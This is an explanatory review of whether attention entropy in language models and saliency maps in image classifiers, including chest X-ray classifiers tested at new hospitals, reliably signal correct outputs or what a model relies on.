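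In one example, a parent asks about giving aspirin to someone who has a fever and weighs 24 kg. The model works out the dose correctly but misses that 24 kg indicates a child, and that children with a fever should not take aspirin. On this account, the attention connecting weight to dose is sharp because the calculation is common in the training data, while the attention that should connect weight to the warning is still diffuse.

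To test the hypothesis, the researchers used five versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. They ran each version on 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers, and recorded the probability of the correct answer and each head's trace. For each step from one version to the next, they labelled the 10% of questions whose answers gained the most probability "learned", the bottom 10% "unlearned" and the rest the control group. At all four steps, the trace fell further for learned questions than for the control group. For unlearned questions, the trace changed much as it did for the control group.

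The pooled difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$), but it is only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also used only correct answers. A misconception that appears often in the training data might produce the same attention spread as a fact, and a wrong answer based on it would then look reliable.

A high trace also doesn't prove that training is unfinished. How much a head changes in training depends on the trace and the size of the correction that reaches the head. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the correction's size. A head that works by averaging over a whole passage would have a high trace even if it needed no further change.

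### A useful signal in some models

The main experiment tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one from Google's Gemma family, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on five datasets: trivia, questions that require combining facts from several passages, medical exam questions, claims to check against evidence, and competition mathematics. Averaged over the datasets, HeadEntropy had an AUROC of 0.736 without training. The best alternative, an older score based on how much each token attends to itself, had 0.685. Stated confidence had 0.655, and token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, had 0.646. HeadEntropy beat each untrained alternative in at least 17 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

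The averages hide large differences between models, as the next table shows. Its last column differs slightly from the figures above because one combination is missing.

| Signal, without training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
| Older attention score | 0.501 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
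| Stated confidence | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0.654 |
| Token entropy | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.642 |

For Llama, HeadEntropy is barely better than guessing, while token entropy works fairly well. HeadEntropy's overall lead also depends heavily on which models were tested, because three of the five belong to the family where it does best. If each family counted once, HeadEntropy would average 0.69 and token entropy 0.67, reducing the lead from 0.10 to 0.02.

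Llama's attention does contain information about correctness, since a probe that learned a separate weight for each head reached 0.879 on trivia questions. But a plain average over the heads was not useful for Llama, even when read in the direction the theory predicted. Perhaps only a few heads carry the signal, or some carry it in the opposite direction, so averaging obscures it.

The paper's main text reports a score of 0.739 for a hidden-state probe trained on one dataset and tested on another, and says that untrained HeadEntropy matches it. But in the appendix, that probe scores only about 0.62, while a probe trained on HeadEntropy's per-head values scores 0.74. The 0.739 is therefore probably the second probe's score. If so, HeadEntropy clearly outperforms the transferred hidden-state probe, and training on its per-head values doesn't help when the probe is tested on a different dataset.

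### Longer text could produce the same pattern

Ostmeier and colleagues don't control for text length, although the trace depends on it. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token always has a trace of zero and the second can't exceed 0.5. If every token spread its attention evenly, the average trace would be 0.95 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.99 for one of 500. Differences this small can change the ranking of the answers, and therefore the AUROC.

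The correctness labels add to the problem because they partly depend on length. The researchers limited responses to 768 tokens and removed unfinished ones only from the training data. In the test data, as in Kirin's mathematics test, unfinished responses usually count as wrong. Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 505 tokens on the medical questions, so some responses probably hit the limit. HeadEntropy did much better on medical questions (0.806) and mathematics (0.879), which tend to require long reasoning, than on the other three datasets (0.632 to 0.693). It hardly worked for Llama, which answers without a separate reasoning section.

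Response length alone can be a strong signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length on a set of 500 mathematics problems, which includes HeadEntropy's score on mathematics within its range. But the link varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to the same problems by length and found that DeepSeek-R1 got only 44.4% of the longest tenth right, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4%, a few points below its best. Length is therefore a less obvious explanation for HeadEntropy's success with Qwen3, although a tight limit on response length would make long answers fail in any model. A suitable check for such signals, described in *U-Space* (2026), is to insert extra reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed, and see whether the score changes.

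### Why the image result can still be right

For images, the spread of attention had almost no relation to correctness, but that study measured a different quantity. It averaged the heads' maps before calculating entropy, whereas HeadEntropy calculates each head's spread first and then averages. Suppose one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B. Each has a trace of zero, so their average is zero. If we average the weights first, A and B get 0.5 each and the trace is 0.5. Two heads that each split their weight evenly between A and B would give the same result, so an average map can't distinguish the two cases.

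The image measure also excluded the heads' attention to the question and their total attention to the image, whereas HeadEntropy covers all tokens.

Response length may matter here too. Many of the image questions needed only a one-word answer, and Llama's answers in the text study were also short, averaging 9 to 48 tokens. In both cases, simple measures of attention spread stayed close to chance, while probes trained on attention did better.

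### Attention sinks

A head's attention may be sharply focused even when no token is relevant. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put most of it on an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning and is often the first in the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in all but the two lowest layers, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gives more than half of its attention to the first token.

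The weight on the first token can have little effect on an attention head's output. The head multiplies each token's value vector, a list of numbers, by that token's weight and adds up the results. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has a much smaller value vector than other tokens, so even a large weight on it adds little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful because they prevent information from different tokens from mixing too much.

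Like the entropy of an image map, the trace doesn't distinguish a sink from a useful focus. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to one token and divides the rest equally among nine others, the trace is 0.19, whether the favoured token is the decisive word in the question or the marker that opens the text. A low average trace can therefore mean that many heads are idle. Sinks may also strengthen the effect of length on the trace. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer, which would raise the trace.

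Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from concentrated attention. They suggest that a model is more likely to make things up when its attention concentrates on sinks, because it relies on general expectations instead of the input. Their detector calculates how much attention each token receives on average from the tokens after it, then feeds the highest values for each head to a classifier trained on correctness labels. Across four models and seven datasets, the detector beat other attention-based detectors in the large majority of comparisons.

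This detector's classifier learns a separate weight for every value it receives, so concentration can count as a sign of error in one head and of correctness in another. The detector's success therefore doesn't show that concentration goes with errors in general. In HeadEntropy, concentration counts as a sign of correctness in every head. Both methods can work on the same model even though their explanations conflict.

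Sinks with large value vectors do affect the output, and Binkowski and colleagues found that their classifier relied mainly on these. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, typically the opening marker, but weaker ones often appeared in the generated answer, especially for mathematics problems. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites evidence that sinks store general information about the input. To interpret a concentrated head, one therefore needs to know at least which token it attends to and how large that token's value vector is.

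### Variation along an answer

An average over a whole answer also hides how attention changes as the model writes. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured attention entropy at 101 evenly spaced positions in each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and logic. They did this in a lower, a middle and an upper layer, and calculated the standard deviation of the entropy across those positions. Unlike Ostmeier and colleagues, they left out unfinished answers.

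Average entropy differed only modestly between right and wrong answers. Its variability differed more, and was higher for wrong answers in the lower and upper layers on all three datasets. Entropy also fell more clearly towards the end for right answers, which the researchers interpret as the model settling on an answer.

For the science questions, Wang and colleagues report the size of the difference as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher variability than a randomly chosen right one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.42 in the lower layer, 0.14 in the middle and 0.45 in the upper. Adding one and dividing by two converts these values to AUROCs of 0.71, 0.57 and about 0.73. The estimates are probably imprecise, because the model gets about 95% of these 1,000 questions right with a standard prompt, which would leave only about 50 wrong answers.

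*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the model's uncertainty, rather than its attention. On mathematics and logic problems, uncertainty falls over the course of both right and wrong solutions, but the curves for the two separate in certain stretches, and the shape of the curve predicts whether the final answer is right.

Sampling every answer at 101 positions puts long and short answers on the same scale, but it doesn't remove the effect of length. Each new token has more earlier tokens to attend to, so entropy can drift further over a long answer than a short one, and this drift increases the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues did not compare variability with answer length or token probability, so it is unclear whether variability is a better signal of correctness than either.

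## Saliency maps that hardly depend on what the model learned

A saliency map attributes a model's final output to regions of the input, whereas attention weights describe one kind of step inside the model. Some popular saliency methods produce almost the same map after researchers replace everything the model has learned with random numbers. Maps from these methods are therefore poor evidence that a model based its answer on the right part of an image, even though saliency maps seem better suited to checking this than attention weights.

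### Why an outline of the object is persuasive

An image classifier computes a score $S$ for each class from the pixel values $x$. The basic saliency map shows the gradient, which is the score's rate of change for each pixel:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

If a model had two inputs and the score $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the gradient would be (3, −0.5). Maps often show only the size of each value, so the first input would appear six times as bright as the second. In a deep network, backpropagation calculates the gradient by working back from the score through the layers to the pixels.

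Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, and several variants give cleaner pictures. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and Integrated Gradients does much the same but first averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the original.

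Some of these variants trace the outline of the object. That outline is already in the photo, so a map could reproduce it whatever the model has learned. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), tracing the outline encourages the belief that these variants reveal how the model decides. A viewer who knows the photo shows a bird sees a bird in the map and concludes that the model recognised it.

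### Two tests with random numbers

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that untrained networks with random weights produce saliency maps much like those of trained networks. They developed this observation into two general tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The parameter randomization test starts with a trained network's map for one image. The researchers replace the weights in the layer closest to the output with random values and recompute the map for the same image. They then randomize the next layer down, and so on, until nothing the network learned is left. At each step they measure how similar the new map is to the original. For Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, this took 17 steps.

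Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed on any network or dataset. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network whose weights were all random.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird in one test photo remained visible after several steps of randomization, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the calculation kept the plus and minus signs. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input image, and an image multiplied by random numbers is still recognisable. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*,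 confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication, which roughly halved the structural similarity between old and new maps. In a text classifier, maps changed after randomization with or without the multiplication, so results for images don't carry over directly to text.

For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, then trained networks in the usual way until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers compared the networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks on the same test images. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too but still highlighted most of the digit, and the digit also stood out clearly with Integrated Gradients. A viewer could therefore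 take these maps as a sign that the model works, even though it is right only by chance.

### A map that needs no model

Edge detectors are simple programs that mark sharp changes in brightness. They need no training and no classifier, yet their pictures closely resemble Guided Backpropagation maps. Adebayo and colleagues show how a gradient can produce edges with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

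$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where the $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all the $a$ values are the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

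Guided Backpropagation has a related weakness. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) cites several studies in which methods that modify backpropagation gave nearly the same map whichever class they were supposed to explain. If the map for "horse" looks like the map for "car", the maps give no reason to believe one answer over the other.

### Did the tests blame the wrong thing?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images confounds the parameter test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may respond to it too. The maps would then be similar because of the task, not because the method is faulty. Many standard photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

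They designed tasks in which the relevant object is only part of the picture. In one, each image combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. After training, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's maps covered both halves. In another task, they added shapes to digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name.

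So Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld accept that its maps hardly differ between trained and random networks on the ordinary digit task, and that no one should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on that model. Their evidence also covers only two methods and relies on readers comparing example maps by eye. For a photo with one centred object, a clean outline still doesn't show whether the network has learned anything.

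Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also proved, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score on the parameter test, because they never resemble each other. Plain gradients may do well on it partly because they are noisy. Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients when the researchers instead blurred the most highlighted patches and measured how far the class score fell. This is compatible with its worse score on the parameter test, because regions that strongly activate the lower layers tend to have a large effect on the output even when the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues recommend using the parameter test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank methods.

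*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. New methods still fail them. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network left the pixel ranking from a method called SplitLRP almost unchanged (rank correlation of about 1.00).

### A watermark that stands out whether or not it matters

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known success of saliency maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined a classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the pixels by passing it back through the model. For some horse photos, the map concentrated on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos in the dataset had such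 a tag, and the classifier had learned to use it.

Later accounts treated the map itself as the evidence. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that an explanation can, in the extreme case, reveal such misbehaviour from a single test image. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) took a highlighted watermark as confirmation that its own network relied on the watermark. That inference works only if the map wouldn't highlight a watermark the network doesn't rely on.

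In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photos, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the answer. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version it appeared on none. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and repeated the training with five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

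Here AUROC measures how well a network separates dogs from cats, not how well a signal detects errors. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on new images where the watermark was linked to dogs as in training. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so they had relied on it. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The researchers then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark,

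$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average importance of all pixels}},$$

so 2 means that the watermark's pixels receive twice the average. They tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, a relative of it called Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. The table gives the networks' AUROC and, for two of the methods, the mean RIW on watermarked images.

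| Watermarks in training | AUROC, watermark linked to dogs | AUROC, link broken | RIW, Integrated Gradients | RIW, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions, and most strongly in networks trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, while the network's condition (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter applied to the photos without any network gave an average RIW of 1.7, the same as the balanced networks.

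The 3% figure somewhat understates the influence of training, because half of the images in that comparison had no watermark. Based on the paper's means and standard errors, the difference between confounded and balanced networks accounts for roughly 9% to 19% of the variation among watermarked images, depending on the method. But someone who inspects one model has no second model to compare it with, so a watermark with 1.7 times the average importance looks as suspicious as one with 2.0 times.

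Some of the watermark's importance may also be genuine. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but lower on watermarked ones, so the watermark did affect their output. A balanced network may use the watermark's pixels to work out what part of the image is underneath. In both cases the map would correctly show that these pixels matter, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

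In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values instead of high ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet in maps from Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, even for confounded networks that relied on it. These methods multiply by the pixel value or come close to doing so, and a white watermark now had values near zero, so their maps could hide the shortcut that a viewer was looking for.

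The pattern was similar when the shortcut was the lightness of the whole image. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photos in one dataset and brightened half of the vehicle photos. The performance of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link between lightness and category was broken. For four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whatever the network had learned. The exception, deconvolution, gave more importance to altered lightness only in networks that had learned to use it.

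These results come from small networks and default settings. They also don't show that every saliency map has this problem, because the five methods don't include plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which did best in the randomization tests.

Clark and colleagues' results also don't overturn the original horse finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't rely on the map alone. When they cut the tag out of horse photos, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the answer changed from car to horse. That classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network. For a neural network trained on the same task, the map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed the output, so in this case LRP did distinguish between two models. Clark and colleagues' results do undermine the shorter version of the story,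 in which a highlighted watermark is enough to prove that a model relies on it. The map can suggest what to remove, but the proof comes from removing it and seeing the output change.

### Better performance without better maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did not find that models got better saliency maps when they stopped using a shortcut. They had expected this improvement, which should occur if saliency maps reveal shortcuts. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on data with a built-in shortcut, and used masks of the relevant region to discourage the network from using anything else. One method, GradMask, penalised saliency outside the mask. Another, ActDiff, scrambled the pixels outside the mask and penalised the network if its hidden state changed.

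The idea worked on artificial images. The task was to tell one cross from two, but a box in the corner indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong one in testing. The ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUROC of 0. Networks trained with GradMask or ActDiff did much better, and their saliency maps highlighted the crosses instead of the box.

On real X-rays, ActDiff improved the network's score but not its saliency map. In the pneumonia training data, 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data the proportions were reversed. The ordinary network scored 0.20, far worse than guessing, and ActDiff raised this to 0.68. But the overlap between the Integrated Gradients map and the boxes that experts drew around the disease fell from 0.05 to 0.02 (1 is a perfect match). GradMask had a better overlap of 0.08 but scored only 0.49, no better than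 guessing.

In a second task, the network had to detect enlarged hearts, and the shortcut was the source of the X-ray. ActDiff improved the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58 but the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Scrambling everything outside the mask during training gave a higher AUROC of 0.77, but an overlap of only 0.38.

One possible explanation is that the maps failed to show what the networks used, as in the watermark experiment. But for pneumonia, the overlap also fell with occlusion, a method that hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. Another possible explanation is that the masks were too crude. The mask for enlarged hearts was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and a network can also find shortcuts inside such a region. Viviano and colleagues also note that they used small datasets with unusually large differences between training and testing.

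Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network on brain scans to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map then fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. But the maps scored better on one test of whether the highlighted areas affected the output, worse on a second and the same on a third.

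The same study shows that the position of a highlight can reveal little about whether an answer is correct. For tumours of the pituitary gland, the ordinary network was right 95% of the time, but the brightest point was inside the tumour in only 7% of images. In at least 88% of images, therefore, the answer was correct even though the brightest point was outside the tumour. The network may have been using clues from elsewhere in the scan, since earlier work showed that the areas outside the tumour can be used to predict the tumour type in this dataset.

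None of these experiments tested whether maps differ between a model's right and wrong answers. A map that passes both randomization tests may reflect the model equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. A map that depends only on the image could still help somewhat in predicting errors if, for example, cluttered images produce messier maps and are also harder to classify. To find out, researchers need to compare the map for each answer with whether that answer was correct, as some have done for chest X-ray classifiers.

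## Saliency maps as an error alarm for chest X-ray classifiers

Medical software often displays a saliency map next to a classifier's output, on the assumption that a doctor will notice when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. This can only work if the maps for wrong outputs look different from the maps for right ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether the maps differ in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They included hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, because classifiers often do worse at such hospitals and a warning would be most useful there.

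### Two classifiers at three sites

The researchers trained two classifiers, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, a classifier decides separately whether each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, is present, which makes 303,768 decisions per model.

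Panels of radiologists agreed on the correct labels for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays. The NIH labels are less reliable because they were text-mined from radiology reports.

For each finding, the classifier gives a probability $p$ and flags the finding if $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the researchers chose using NIH data. The decision margin measures how far the probability is from the threshold:

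$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, a probability of 0.7 gives a margin of about 1.7. The size of the margin serves as the model's confidence in its decision, so it is the baseline a saliency map has to beat.

Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong. The kinds of errors also changed between sites. DenseNet detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (1 of 121). It still ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it fairly well (AUROC 0.83), so the problem was the threshold.

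### Does the map highlight the right place?

Chapagai and colleagues used Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random groups of pixels many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Their version of SHAP averages gradients over blends of the X-ray with other X-rays. LIME and SHAP take much more computation than Grad-CAM, so the researchers ran them on at most 500 X-rays per site.

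The study first compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 expert-outlined findings from Stanford. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet and 38.1% with ViT. Other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, and 88.8% of their points fell inside the outline.

The hit rate depended heavily on the finding. With DenseNet, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to hit because it fills a large area near the centre of the picture. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) similarly reports that Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on small findings with complex shapes. It also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident, which gave some reason to hope that a well-placed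 map goes with a correct answer.

But hit rates can't settle the matter, because a wrong flag has no correct location. If the patient doesn't have pneumonia, there is nothing to outline. Chapagai and colleagues therefore needed a measure that works for right and wrong flags alike, and they chose anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}.$$

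The chest region is an area around the lungs and heart that a separate program finds in each X-ray. If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the whole image gives an enrichment of 1.

Enrichment is a coarse measure, because a map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right lung can have the same enrichment as a perfect map. But it should detect a map that highlights a shoulder or a label at the edge of the film, a mistake a doctor could easily see. Such maps were rare with DenseNet. At every site, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags, and fewer than 3% of flags were below 1.

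### Three hypotheses and their results

The researchers set three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. For DenseNet, this was true of five out of six findings at Stanford and four out of ten in Hanoi, and none became more concentrated. For ViT, maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others. Maps therefore change with the hospital, but their change doesn't show whether the classifier has become less reliable.

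The second hypothesis was that right flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The third was that adding enrichment to the model's confidence would improve error detection at the new hospitals. To test the third, the researchers combined the margin with a second confidence signal, how closely the model's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image agree. They fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, and evaluated both versions on the other patients. The table gives the AUROC for separating right flags from wrong ones.

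| Signal | DenseNet, NIH | DenseNet, Stanford | DenseNet, Hanoi | ViT, NIH | ViT, Stanford | ViT, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment (Grad-CAM) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Mirror-image agreement | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.489 | 0.579 | 0.612 | 0.550 |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Margin and agreement | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.676 |
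| Margin, agreement and enrichment | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.678 |

Enrichment detected errors at close to chance level for every model and site except DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment to the two confidence signals raised the AUROC by at most 0.005. The highest upper limit of any 95% interval for this gain was 0.0104, so a gain above 0.011 is unlikely for either model at any site.

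The margin was a modest but useful signal. When the researchers kept the half of DenseNet's Hanoi flags with the largest margins, the share of wrong flags fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment only lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag, with 64.8% wrong instead of 63.6%.

Grad-CAM's maps failed as an error alarm even though they passed the parameter randomization test, which means they depended on what the models had learned. For ViT, they were also a poor explanation, since their enrichment hardly correlated with that of LIME and SHAP. But LIME and SHAP were no better as alarms for ViT, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

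### Why the detector got worse in Hanoi

For DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646, although enrichment alone was more informative there than anywhere else. The weight the detector had learned at NIH caused the drop.

The detector is a logistic model, which combines its signals the way a linear probe combines activations. At NIH, among flags with the same margin and mirror-image agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so enrichment received a weight of −0.071. The researchers had rescaled each signal to a standard deviation of one, so a one-standard-deviation increase in enrichment multiplied the estimated odds that the flag was correct by $e^{-0.071}$, or about 0.93.

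In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. Refitting the detector on Hanoi data gave concentration a weight of +0.348, which multiplies the odds that a flag is right by about 1.42. The detector fitted on NIH data still lowered its estimate for concentrated maps, so it marked down the flags that deserved more trust.

Refitting requires correct labels from the new hospital, and it didn't help much. With the local weight, enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024), so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The researchers added this analysis after the planned tests, so it is exploratory.

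The word "reversal" overstates the change. At NIH, the interval for enrichment alone ran from 0.468 to 0.502, so the relation went from almost nothing to moderately positive. Enrichment was not the only signal that transferred badly, since combining the margin with mirror-image agreement had already lowered the Hanoi AUROC from 0.685 to 0.669.

### The role of which findings the model flagged

Chapagai and colleagues caution that much of the difference between NIH and Hanoi probably reflects which findings DenseNet flagged and how often each was wrong. Suppose, for example, that a model produces 100 flags for enlarged hearts, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), all with an enrichment of 1.4. Enrichment then can't separate right from wrong within either group. But the pooled AUROC is 0.40 if 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags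 are right, and 0.60 if those counts are swapped.

The Hanoi data partly fit this pattern. DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, with a median enrichment of 1.33. Only 58 Hanoi X-rays showed infiltration, so at least 70% of these flags were wrong. The 179 flags for enlarged hearts had a median enrichment of 1.94, and 309 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so most of those flags could have been right. Low enrichment scores may have been linked to errors mainly because infiltration flags tended to have low scores and were usually wrong.

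The results for individual findings support this explanation. Within a single finding, the median AUROC of DenseNet's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Among combinations of finding and site with enough flags, enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 for DenseNet and none of 23 for ViT, while the margin beat chance in 14 and 18 of them, respectively. Testing each finding separately would therefore remove most of the reversal, but enrichment would still perform close to chance.

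LIME and SHAP showed the same change for DenseNet. LIME's AUROC rose from 0.496 on NIH to 0.600 on Hanoi, and SHAP's rose from 0.454 to 0.556. So the change wasn't specific to Grad-CAM, but a different mix of findings could have affected all three methods in the same way.

Two other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. Some NIH flags counted as wrong probably marked real findings that the report-based labels had missed, so their maps would look like those of correct flags. All the Hanoi images were also taken with the beam passing from back to front, compared with 62% of the NIH images.

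### Missed findings

The maps were more informative when the model didn't flag a finding, but in the opposite direction from what a doctor might expect. For DenseNet, maps for missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than maps for absent findings. Using high enrichment as the sign of a correct decision gave an AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Using low enrichment instead gives 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

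Chapagai and colleagues interpret a concentrated map here as a near miss, where the model found evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin measures much the same thing, with AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. At Stanford, where many thresholds no longer fit, reversed enrichment did as well as the margin.

When the researchers refitted the detector at Stanford, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT. In Hanoi, it improved detection by 0.024 for DenseNet. These are the study's clearest gains, but they depended on local labels. For DenseNet, enrichment's weight was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi but only −0.01 at NIH, so a detector fitted at NIH would have made almost no use of it. The researchers think a hospital with labelled cases would do better using them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

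### Why the map is not a second opinion

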